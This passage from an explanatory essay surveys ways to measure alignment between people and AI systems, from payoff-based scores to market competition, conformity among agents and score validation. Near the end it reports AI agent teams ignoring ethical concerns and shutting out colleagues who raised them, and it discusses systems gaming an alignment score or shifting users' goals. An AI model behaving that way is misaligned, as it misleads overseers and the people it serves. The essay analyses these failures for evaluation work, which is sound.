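| **This car takes the beachfront** | 2 | 0 |

Each car gets a higher payoff on the autobahn, whatever the other car does. If each pursues only its own payoff, both take the autobahn and get 3. If one took the beachfront instead, it would get 2 and the other would get 6, for an average of 4, the highest achievable. The ideal average is 6, which would require each car to have the autobahn to itself.

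These numbers separate two problems that a conflict value would combine. The cars lose the difference between 3 and 4 because they don't cooperate, and they could recover it by taking turns on the beachfront. The difference between 4 and 6 comes from the conflict itself, and the cars can't remove it by driving differently.

A car's goals may also differ from its passenger's. Sourbut and colleagues call this a problem of control, as opposed to cooperation, and divide both kinds of problem into alignment and capability. For example, a car might take the autobahn although its passenger prefers the scenic road (alignment), or take the wrong road because it miscalculated (capability).

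### Measuring alignment from payoffs

The same preferences can have many different payoff scales, so Sourbut and colleagues first *normalise* the payoffs. In their experiments, they subtract a party's average payoff from each of its payoffs, then divide by the square root of the sum of the squared results. They call the number they divide by the magnitude of the payoffs. It shows how strong the party's preferences are. The alignment between one person and one AI system is:

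individual alignment = 1 − ½ × distance between their normalised payoffs

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. One passenger, invented for this example, values the beachfront at 6 and the autobahn at 2 and doesn't mind traffic.

| This car, other car | Car's payoff | Normalised | Passenger's payoff | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3 | 0.06 | 2 | −0.50 |
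| Autobahn, beachfront | 6 | 0.75 | 2 | −0.50 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | 2 | −0.17 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0 | −0.64 | 6 | 0.50 |

The distance is 1.90, so the individual alignment is 0.05, close to the minimum of 0 for exactly opposite preferences. Identical preferences score 1, even if one party's payoffs are ten times as large as the other's.

Intermediate values are less intuitive. With this normalisation, the score depends only on the correlation between the two sets of payoffs, and uncorrelated preferences score 0.29. A car that is indifferent between all four outcomes scores 0.5, because its normalised payoffs are all 0. In the misalignment model, by contrast, an agent without a goal normally has no conflict with anyone.

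For a group of AI systems, Sourbut and colleagues imagine one more system whose only aim is to maximise everyone's total payoff. Its payoffs are the sum of the others' centred payoffs, divided by the sum of their magnitudes. They then measure how far each real system's normalised payoffs are from the imaginary one's:

collective alignment = 1 − average distance from the imaginary system, weighted by magnitude

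Each of the two cars is 0.65 away, so their collective alignment is 0.35. If one car had much stronger preferences, its distance would count for more.

This difference matters when an analyst infers an AI system's payoffs from its choices. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues estimated for language models have no absolute size. An analyst can still use them to calculate individual alignment, because normalising removes size anyway. But collective alignment requires comparable sizes, so the analyst again has to compare how much different parties care.

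### Separating alignment from capability

Alignment depends on the payoffs of every possible outcome, while capability depends on what the AI systems actually do. Sourbut and colleagues define a system's individual capability as where its payoff falls between the worst and best it could get, given how the others behave, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the other car takes the autobahn, a car that also takes the autobahn gets a payoff of 3, the best available, and has a capability of 1. A car that takes the beachfront gets 2, the worst available, and has a capability of 0.

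Collective capability is measured from the average payoff at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no one can gain by changing only their own choice. In this example, both cars take the autobahn at equilibrium, for an average payoff of 3. If the cars are individually capable, their collective capability is 0 at an average of 3, 0.5 at 3.5 and 1 at 4. A car that takes the beachfront to let the other use the autobahn would look individually incapable, because it could switch and get 3 instead of 2. An analyst should therefore observe AI systems on their own as well as together.

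Sourbut and colleagues prove that these four measures are independent, in the sense that any three can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value from 0 to 1. They also prove an upper limit on how far people's average payoff can fall short of the best achievable:

shortfall ≤ misalignment + r × (individual mistakes + missed cooperation) + remainder

The first term grows as individual alignment falls, and faster for people with strong preferences. Individual mistakes are the payoff the AI systems could lose by choosing badly on their own. Missed cooperation is the difference between the best achievable average and the worst equilibrium, multiplied by (1 − collective capability). The factor r converts the AI systems' payoffs into people's. The remainder can be 0 if the AI systems are perfectly aligned with one another or if the same conversion works for everyone.

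If both passengers have the same payoffs as their cars, there is no misalignment and r is 1. The cars make no individual mistakes, and with a collective capability of 0, missed cooperation is (1 − 0) × (4 − 3), or 1. The limit equals the actual shortfall, 4 − 3. A separate result uses collective alignment to limit the difference between the ideal and the best achievable. For the cars, this limit is 2.83, and the actual difference is 2.

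Perfect control alone guarantees very little welfare. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which every AI system is capable and perfectly aligned with its user, yet the only equilibrium loses almost all the achievable welfare. High collective alignment doesn't always prevent this loss either.

Perfect scores on individual alignment and both kinds of capability ensure that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off, but they don't ensure the highest total for people. Suppose Ruth would gain 1 from the wholesaler, Dennis would gain 2 from the farm, and an assistant negotiates for each of them. Ruth's assistant values the wholesaler at 10, and Dennis's values the farm at 2. Normalising removes the exaggeration, so both assistants have an individual alignment of 1. But if the assistants maximise the total of their own valuations, they choose the wholesaler, although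 the farm would give Ruth and Dennis more in total. An analyst should therefore check whether assistants press their users' claims with similar force.

To test the theory, Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. People's average payoff rose with each measure, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games. In larger games, with up to 1,000 outcomes, the general pattern held but the theoretical limits were looser. Random games are a reasonable check on the mathematics but weak evidence of how much alignment matters among real assistants, whose payoffs aren't random.

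They also tried to estimate the measures from limited observations, using games with up to 10,000 outcomes. The analyst sees a sample of outcomes and the payoffs to every person and AI system, and applies the alignment formulas to that sample. Capability was much harder to estimate because the analyst has to compare what happened with better and worse alternatives, which may never be observed if the AI systems always behave the same way. If payoffs are never negative and the analyst observes the systems both alone and together, the analyst can calculate upper limits on capability.

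Even the alignment estimate is hard to make for a real assistant, because it requires payoffs as input. Ruth could provide hers by rating a sample of past orders, but the analyst would have to infer the assistant's from its choices. The model also assumes that each person has exactly one AI system and takes no action themselves, so it doesn't fit an assistant that Ruth and Dennis share.

### Agreement on every objective

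Trades and averages both let a good result on one issue make up for a bad one elsewhere. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, rules this out by setting a separate tolerance for each objective. Each of N agents, who may be people or AI systems, has an expectation of how well a situation scores on each of M objectives, from 0 to 1. For every objective and every pair of agents, the following must hold:

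probability that their expectations differ by at most ε > 1 − δ

Here ε is the tolerance and δ is the accepted chance of failure, and both can vary between objectives. Suppose Ruth expects the assistant's replies to score 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.90 for privacy, and the assistant expects 0.78 and 0.60. The gaps are 0.02 and 0.30, with an average of 0.16. If the tolerance is 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.05 for privacy, they agree on helpfulness but fail on privacy, so they fail overall no matter how closely they agree on helpfulness.

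Nayebi mainly asks how much the agents must communicate to reach this kind of agreement. In his procedure, they take turns stating their expectations for an objective, and each statement lets the others rule out some situations they had thought possible. Because they may start with different background beliefs, they continue until their current beliefs could all have come from the same background beliefs. They then adopt those shared background beliefs and keep exchanging expectations until their expectations differ by no more than the tolerance.

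The bounds below are from the 2026 version and differ from those in earlier versions. D is the number of possible situations for an objective, and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are.

| Setting | Bound, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|
| Any procedure, in the hardest cases | At least M × N² × log(1/ε) bits |
| Procedures that first establish shared beliefs and in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually, in the hardest cases | At least M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)) bits |
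| Agents with unlimited computing power | At most M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ ÷ (ε² × δ²) messages |
| Agents with limited computing power | At most a time that grows exponentially with N² × D |

Under the first bound, doubling the number of objectives doubles the minimum communication in the hardest cases. Going from 3 agents to 30 multiplies it by 100, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. The bounds omit constant factors, so they describe growth but can't be used to calculate how many messages the café needs.

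Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and that developers should focus on a small set people can agree on. This follows if the list of values is very long, as it would be if nearly every situation needed its own objective. For a list of eight or twenty issues, growth in proportion to M isn't much of an obstacle, and the number of possible situations is likely to be a bigger problem.

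Limited computing power makes the guarantees far worse. For two agents with shared initial beliefs, one objective and very loose tolerances, Nayebi's upper bound on the number of basic operations far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. This upper bound is for one procedure, so it doesn't show that two real agents would need that long. But he also proves that some cases take exponential time for any procedure that relies on the same kind of random sampling, because such sampling seldom finds rare events. If one complaint in 10,000 involves a severe allergic reaction, an analyst who samples complaints at random will need about 10,000 to expect one such case. Nayebi recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety, which here means writing the allergy complaint and testing it directly.

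His framework is about expectations, and people can share expectations while wanting different things. Ruth and Dennis may agree that the farm's milk costs 30% more and still choose different suppliers. The framework also assumes that agents report their expectations honestly and has no importance weights. An analyst can set stricter tolerances for more serious objectives, but tolerances don't record who cares about each objective. I would borrow the rule that every objective must pass and apply it to conflict values, without relying on the communication bounds.

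### Competing providers

So far, each person has had to use a particular AI system. If people can choose between systems, they may be served well even when every provider is misaligned with them. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) analyses when this happens. One of its examples is a diagnostic assistant sponsored by a drug manufacturer that wants doctors to prescribe its products.

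In the model, each provider first commits to how its AI will converse. Each user then picks the provider that serves them best, talks to its AI and makes a decision. The results depend on whether providers can *personalise* (vary the AI's behaviour by user) or must offer everyone the same anonymous AI.

The weaker of the two conditions, Weak Market Alignment, requires each provider's payoff to be a sum of separate components, one for each user's decision. It also requires each user's payoff to be a combination of the providers' components for that user, with no negative weights. Suppose the providers are two drug manufacturers and the user is a doctor. Each manufacturer favours its own drugs but also benefits when the right patients get them, so the average of their components equals the doctor's payoff. The doctor's payoff then meets the second requirement, even though neither manufacturer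 is aligned with the doctor.

With personalisation, this condition guarantees every user a good result in every equilibrium among the providers. To prove this by contradiction, suppose the doctor is getting a poor service. Either manufacturer could then offer a better one and win the doctor over. If that would raise the doctor's payoff by, say, 0.2, at least one of the payoff's two components must rise by 0.2 or more, because the payoff is their average. The manufacturer whose component rises that much would have gained by offering the better service, so the original situation wasn't an equilibrium.

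The guarantee is relative to a perfectly aligned provider who knows only what all the relevant providers know. When the condition holds only approximately, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error.

An anonymous model can fail under the same condition. Collina and colleagues construct a case with two providers and two users who have identical preferences. With one choice of their numbers, it works like this:

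- The first provider gets 1/3 if the first user finds the right answer and 2/3 if the second user gives up. The second provider has the opposite preferences.
- A user gets 1 for the right answer, 0.1 for giving up and 0.05 on average for a blind guess.

An anonymous model informs either both users or neither. If a provider informs both, it gets 1/3, and if neither provider reveals anything, both users give up and each provider gets 2/3. Neither provider can gain by speaking up, so the users get 0.1 instead of 1. With personalisation, the first provider could inform the first user without informing the second. (The proof shows that a bad equilibrium can exist with anonymous models, not that every equilibrium is bad.)

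Anonymous models can still serve everyone well under Strong Market Alignment. This condition requires each relevant provider's payoff to be a combination of users' payoffs with no negative weights, and each user's payoff to have a positive weight for at least one of those providers. The guarantee also requires either that providers can reveal everything they know or that users lose little by spending one round of the conversation identifying themselves. New users can break this guarantee for existing ones, which can't happen with personalisation. In one example, a provider begins to benefit when a new user gives up, and the original user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3.

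Collina and colleagues used survey answers from OpinionQA to test whether the two conditions are plausible. They treated its American demographic groups as users and its language models as providers. A group's payoff for an answer was the share of its members who chose it, and a model's payoff was the probability it assigned to that answer.

Weighted combinations of models matched the groups' opinions substantially better than the best single model or a plain average did, and adding more models improved the fit. Some groups were harder to match than others. Among groups defined by political ideology, the very conservative group was consistently the hardest.

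Strong Market Alignment was harder to satisfy. Its average error was about 30–40% larger, and the theory multiplies that error by a factor that is large when no provider gives much weight to a group. With a single model, this factor ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000 for the worst-served political group. Adding one or two models reduced it by orders of magnitude. But even with a factor of 7, an error of 0.05 would allow a loss of up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee could be nearly useless.

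The test also measured average errors, while the theorems depend on the worst error over every possible decision and situation. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that a small average error is necessary but not sufficient. The models weren't competing for users, so the test shows only that the preferences might fit the theory. Real users would also have to recognise which assistant serves them best, and Collina and colleagues assume that they do.

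A high human–AI misalignment score can overstate the harm when people can easily switch providers, because the score averages over all providers while each user needs only one good one. An analyst who already weights providers by their reach could therefore also report each person's conflict with the best provider available to them.

### Choosing a measure

Payoffs take a lot of work to collect. With eight issues and two options for each, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible outcomes, and each party may value every outcome differently. A misalignment score for the same issues needs only one conflict value for each pair of options. It is usually more practical to draw up the issue profile first and collect payoffs only for the few disputes where a trade or a failure to cooperate could change the result.

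| Measure | What it needs | What it returns | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue profile and misalignment score | Goals, conflict values and, if used, importance weights | Conflict from 0 to 1 by issue, pair or population | To find out who disagrees about what |
| Axelrod's conflict of interest | Two parties' payoffs from each possible agreement and from none | The share of their joint demands that no agreement can satisfy | To see whether two parties have a good compromise available |
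| Individual alignment | A person's and an AI system's payoffs over the same outcomes | 0 for opposite preferences, 1 for identical ones | To compare an AI system's preferences with those of the person it acts for |
| Collective alignment | Several parties' payoffs on comparable scales | 1 for identical preferences, less as they diverge | To judge how far conflict keeps a group from its ideal outcome |
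| Individual and collective capability | Observed behaviour and the payoffs of the alternatives | The share of the attainable benefit that the AI systems achieve | To find out whether bad results come from incompetence or poor cooperation |
| Agreement on every objective | Each agent's expectations, with a tolerance and a failure rate for each objective | A pass or fail for each objective | When success on one objective can't excuse failure on another |
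| Market alignment | Providers' and users' payoffs | How closely the providers, taken together, cover each user's preferences | When users can choose between AI systems |

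## Checking a score before relying on it

An analyst can apply any of these measures correctly and still get a number that doesn't help predict disputes or harm. Kierans and colleagues checked their formula with five simulations. In each, they created an artificial population, gave every agent a goal and changed one kind of input. Weights and conflict values are 1 unless the table shows otherwise.

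| What they varied | Set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of issues | Up to 100 agents with random goals, one to five issues, three goals in each | Scores varied widely in small populations, then settled near 0.67 however many issues there were |
| Number of goals | Up to 100 agents with random goals, four issues, two to five goals in each | More goals gave higher scores, from about 0.50 with two to 0.80 with five |
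| Weights | One goal's holders had a weight between 0 and 1 on one issue, with one to four issues and two or four goals in each | The score rose with the weight, but less when there were more issues |
| Distribution of goals | 1,000 agents, one issue, two to five goals, with one goal's share running from 0 to 100% | The score peaked when all the goals were equally common and fell to 0 when everyone agreed |
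| Level of conflict | 120 agents, one to three issues, up to ten goals in each, conflict values from 0.25 to 1, random weights from 0.25 to 0.75 | The score rose with conflict and with the number of goals, and populations with the same average conflict got similar scores |

The paper gives the population in the weight experiment as 1,000 agents in the text but 100 in the graph's caption. This discrepancy hardly affects the result, because the average score doesn't depend on the number of agents when goals are random, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the published code.

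A few lines of algebra predict all five results. If k goals are equally likely, any two agents conflict with probability (k − 1)/k, whatever the population size. A larger population only reduces the spread of the score. With three goals and one issue, the standard deviation is 0.47 for two agents, 0.07 for ten and 0.007 for a hundred. In the weight experiment, with two goals and one issue, the score should be 0.5 × √weight, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. With four issues it runs only from 0.375 to 0.5, because the other three issues don't change.

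The simulations are therefore a good test of the program, because if the scores had settled anywhere else, there would have been a mistake in the code. Kierans and colleagues conclude that the experiments "validate key properties" of the model, which is fair if they mean mathematical properties. But the simulations didn't include disputes, complaints or harm, so they can't show that a population scoring 0.6 has more disputes or suffers more harm than one scoring 0.3.

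### Testing a score against real conflicts

No later paper appears to have tested the model on deployed AI systems. Kierans and colleagues left "more thorough verification for future work" in their 2022 workshop paper, and the 2025 version suggests applying the model to existing simulations of interacting agents. Few other researchers work on the subject. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) examined 281 alignment papers from a computational linguistics archive and found that most dealt with technical questions and safety constraints, with comparatively little on whether systems' values are compatible with those of whole populations.

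Economists have run the kind of test that is missing here, checking whether measures of ethnic division predict civil conflict. Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2012), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, studied 138 countries from 1960 to 2008, mostly in five-year periods. Their main outcome was whether a country had an internal armed conflict that killed 25 or more people in battle in at least one year of the period. They tried to predict this outcome from fractionalization, from polarization, which gives large groups extra weight, and from the Greenberg–Gini index, which is fractionalization with graded distances between groups.

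No data existed on how far the groups differed in what they wanted from government, so Esteban and colleagues used the distance between the groups' languages instead. They also controlled for population, income, oil and diamonds, mountains, separated territory, democracy and conflict in the previous period.

Polarization and fractionalization both predicted conflict. Raising polarization from the 20th percentile of countries to the 80th, with everything else at its average, raised the probability of conflict from about 13% to 29%. The same change in fractionalization raised it from 12% to 25%. The Greenberg–Gini index, divided by population as the theory of Esteban and colleagues requires, had a negative effect. This estimate holds the other two indices constant, so it doesn't mean that more divided countries are more peaceful. Esteban and colleagues interpret it as a sign that groups in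 open conflict are unusually cohesive. Of the three indices, this one is the most like a graded issue score, so such a score won't necessarily rise with actual conflict.

Their theory also predicts when each index matters. Polarization should matter more when groups fight over something the winners all share, such as political power, and fractionalization should matter more when they fight over something divisible, such as oil revenue. Tests using measures of autocracy and oil reserves supported this. In a café where the staff share a starting time and divide the tips, polarization could better predict disputes over the starting time, and fractionalization could better predict disputes over tips.

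The study is also a good example of how to check a result. Esteban and colleagues repeated it with higher death-toll thresholds for conflict, with Africa, Asia and Latin America left out in turn, and with different measures of distance. They also replaced the ethnic groups with every language listed in a linguistic database, which raised Mexico's count from four groups to 291. Polarization still predicted conflict, but fractionalization no longer did so reliably, because it treats neighbouring dialects and unrelated languages as equally different. The misalignment score has the same weakness when an analyst splits goals finely and gives every difference a conflict value of 1.

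The findings are correlations, and language is an imperfect proxy for what people want. Some countries, such as Haiti, had conflicts despite low polarization and fractionalization. Esteban and colleagues had data for only 53 countries when they added a measure of group cohesion. Results about civil wars also can't be carried over to complaints about chatbots.

A chain of 60 cafés could test a misalignment score by calculating it for each branch, then counting refund disputes over the next six months. The chain should check whether the score improves on a prediction based on the branch's size and past disputes, which are much easier to collect. It should fix the formula before it sees the new disputes, so that it can't try several until one fits.

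### Does the ranking survive?

Few analysts have 60 branches to study, but any analyst can check how much a result depends on their own choices. Suppose the café is choosing between two assistants. Assistant A gives store credit for complaints and sends no marketing messages. Assistant B gives cash and sends a weekly offer. The analyst asks 20 customers, who all want cash. Six of them don't want messages, and the other 14 have no preference about messages.

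If the conflict value for store credit is 0.4 and every weight is 1, assistant A's human–AI score is (0.4 + 0) ÷ 2, or 0.20. Assistant B conflicts completely with six of the 20 customers over messages, so its score is (0 + 0.3) ÷ 2, or 0.15. Assistant B ranks better because its score is lower, but several reasonable changes reverse the ranking.

| Change | Assistant A | Assistant B | Better score |
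|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.15 | B |
| Store credit has a conflict value of 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.15 | B |
| Store credit has a conflict value of 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | A |
| Customers' weights are 0.5 for refunds and 0.8 for messages | 0.10 | 0.12 | A |
| The list includes access to human staff, where four customers conflict with B | 0.13 | 0.17 | A |

The fourth row uses only the weights of the customers, who are the affected party. Adding an issue on which neither assistant conflicts with anyone would lower both scores but couldn't change their order.

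It helps to find the conflict value at which the ranking reverses, which is 0.3 for store credit. The owners may find it hard to say whether the right value is 0.4 or 0.5, but they only need to decide whether it is above 0.3. They could do this by counting how often, in real complaints, store credit would have left the customer without what they wanted.

The 20 customers are also only a sample. To see how much that matters, the analyst can *resample* them. A computer draws 20 customers from the original 20, allowing repeats, and recalculates both scores, thousands of times. Assistant B is ahead in about 77% of the draws, assistant A in 11%, and they tie in the rest. About 95% of assistant B's scores fall between 0.05 and 0.25. Assistant A's score never changes, because every customer in the sample wants cash. This makes it look more certain than it is, since resampling can't add a customer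 who prefers store credit when the original 20 include none.

If the analyst also draws the conflict value for store credit at random from between 0.2 and 0.6, assistant B is ahead in about 73% of the draws. This shows that the evidence favours B but isn't conclusive. The 73% isn't the probability that B is better, because it depends on the chosen range. A survey of 10,000 customers would give a precise estimate of the share who dislike messages, but it wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the conflict value for store credit, which is the same for every customer.

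For scores that compare people with one another, the analyst should resample people rather than pairs, because 20 people form 190 pairs but have only 20 opinions. The program should also skip any pair made up of two copies of the same person. Copies always agree, so including them would lower the score by about 5% on average with 20 people. If the population is just Ruth, Dennis and the assistant, the analyst has already counted everyone and has no reason to resample people. The assistant's answers can still vary between calls, so the analyst can resample those.

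*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) checks whether counting AI judges' ratings of their own runs would change its ranking of 12 models. Four judges rated how badly each model had behaved, and the benchmark used the median rating. In 96.5% of cases, at least three of the four agreed on whether a run counted as misaligned. The main results excluded judges' ratings of their own runs. Including them would have changed the verdict on 6 of 318 runs but not the ranking. This check can't rule out a mistake that all four judges share.

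### When agents influence one another

Resampling assumes that the agents will still hold their recorded goals when they meet. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to language models' opinions in a group. Most of their experiments used 50 agents running on the same model. A program picked one agent at a time, showed it which of two opinions each of the others supported, and asked which one it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and saw no arguments. The researchers tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from gun control to tea and coffee.

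One formula fitted almost all the results:

chance of choosing the first opinion = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (m + h)))

Here m is the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, h is the model's own leaning, and β is how strongly it follows the majority. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Suppose h is 0.2 and β is 2. An agent then chooses the first opinion 69% of the time if the group is evenly split, but only 6% of the time if 95% of the others support the second. So a group that starts with a large majority for the second opinion can keep that majority, even though its members would tend to choose the first from an even split. When β is 2, this can happen whenever the leaning is weaker than about 0.27.

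For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where such states can last. The figure was about 60% for the Gemini model in the study and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the prediction, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of agents on the side opposite to their leaning. The formula correctly predicted which opinion pairs would keep groups on that side and which would let them recover.

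Outsiders can also change a group's opinion. On one question about gender, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, then removed them, and the group kept the new opinion. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues report that for some opinion pairs, adding fewer than 10% adversarial agents was enough to change the group's opinion.

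Suppose people share the models' original leaning. The human–AI score could be close to 0 when the analyst questions the agents one at a time, but close to 1 after the group tips. The AI–AI score would be close to 0 both times, since the agents agree with one another before and after. An analyst who used only individual tests and the AI–AI score would miss the change.

In this study, "misaligned" means opposed to the models' own leaning, which may differ from what people want. A group of models that leans towards cats but ends up supporting dogs counts as misaligned. All nine models were small or lightweight, and the researchers turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning where it was available. They expect the problem to get worse because more capable models follow majorities more closely. It is a separate question whether that holds for agents that can remember, reason and argue.

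Agents can also produce a bad result together without changing their minds. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with teams working as a consultancy or as software developers. According to Anthropic's summary, the teams' solutions were more effective but less ethical. In the consultancy, agents with a narrow task such as financial projections did it without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. When other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored the concerns and then left those agents out of later emails. A record of each agent's goals might not show this problem, because the failure comes from how the team divides its work.

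An analyst should measure interacting systems alone, together, and in a group where most of them start on the wrong side of the issue. Judging the group's finished work separately would catch failures that the systems' stated goals don't show.

### When the score becomes a target

If policymakers set required scores for new models, as Kierans and colleagues suggest, vendors would have a reason to lower the score in whatever way is easiest. They could pad the list of issues, claim low weights for their systems, or train the systems to answer near the middle of every scale.

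A pass mark can encourage evasion. Suppose the law requires a human–AI score of at most 0.2 on every issue. If people are evenly split between two mutually exclusive policies, any assistant that applies one policy to everyone scores 0.5 and fails, while an assistant with no goal scores 0 and passes, even if it is useless. A regulator should compare each system with the best score a useful system could achieve on that issue, and require an explanation for any "no goal" result.

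Vendors can also get a better score by chance if they repeat a test and submit only the lowest result. If 30% of people conflict with a system on some issue and each test uses a new sample of 100 people, the lowest of ten scores will be about 0.23 on average instead of 0.30. The regulator can prevent this by running the test itself or by requiring vendors to register every test in advance.

A system can also lower the score by changing what people want, which is harder to notice. An assistant that persuades customers to accept store credit lowers the score as much as one that starts giving refunds. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how it persuaded them. Recording people's goals before they use the system, and comparing them with those of similar people who don't use it, would at least show that the score fell because people's goals changed.

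*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) traces misalignment to three sources: badly specified objectives, unequal access to information, and people whose interests differ. A misalignment score covers the first and third because it compares goals across many parties, but it doesn't measure whether anyone can check what a system is doing. A vendor can game the score because it knows far more than the regulator about how it trained and tested its product. The regulator should therefore choose the population, issues, conflict values and weights, keep some test cases secret until the vendor submits the system, and continue to check the system's behaviour after release.

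### A checklist for a published score

LaCroix argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what we give up to get that alignment, rather than whether it is aligned in the abstract. The questions below apply this to a published score. If readers can't answer the first five from the report, they don't know what the score measures. If they can't answer questions 7 and 8, they shouldn't use it to choose between two systems with similar scores.

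1. Which people and AI systems does the score count, and who is affected but left out?
2. Who chose the issues, and did they do so before seeing any results?
3. How did the analyst find out what each agent wants, and how many answers are missing?
4. Who assigned the conflict values, what do 0, 0.5 and 1 mean on each issue, and how much did the assessors disagree?
5. Whose importance weights does the score use, and how does it combine them?
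6. What are the scores for each issue and each kind of pair, and which two agents conflict most?
7. How much does the score change when the analyst resamples the agents?
8. Which conflict value, weight or change to the issue list would reverse the ranking?
9. When did the measurement take place, on which model versions, and did the AI systems interact first?
10. Has anyone compared the scores with complaints, cancellations, injuries or other outcomes?
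11. Who benefits from a low score, and could they have influenced the inputs or chosen the best of several tests?
12. Can the people the system serves worst see their own score and challenge it?
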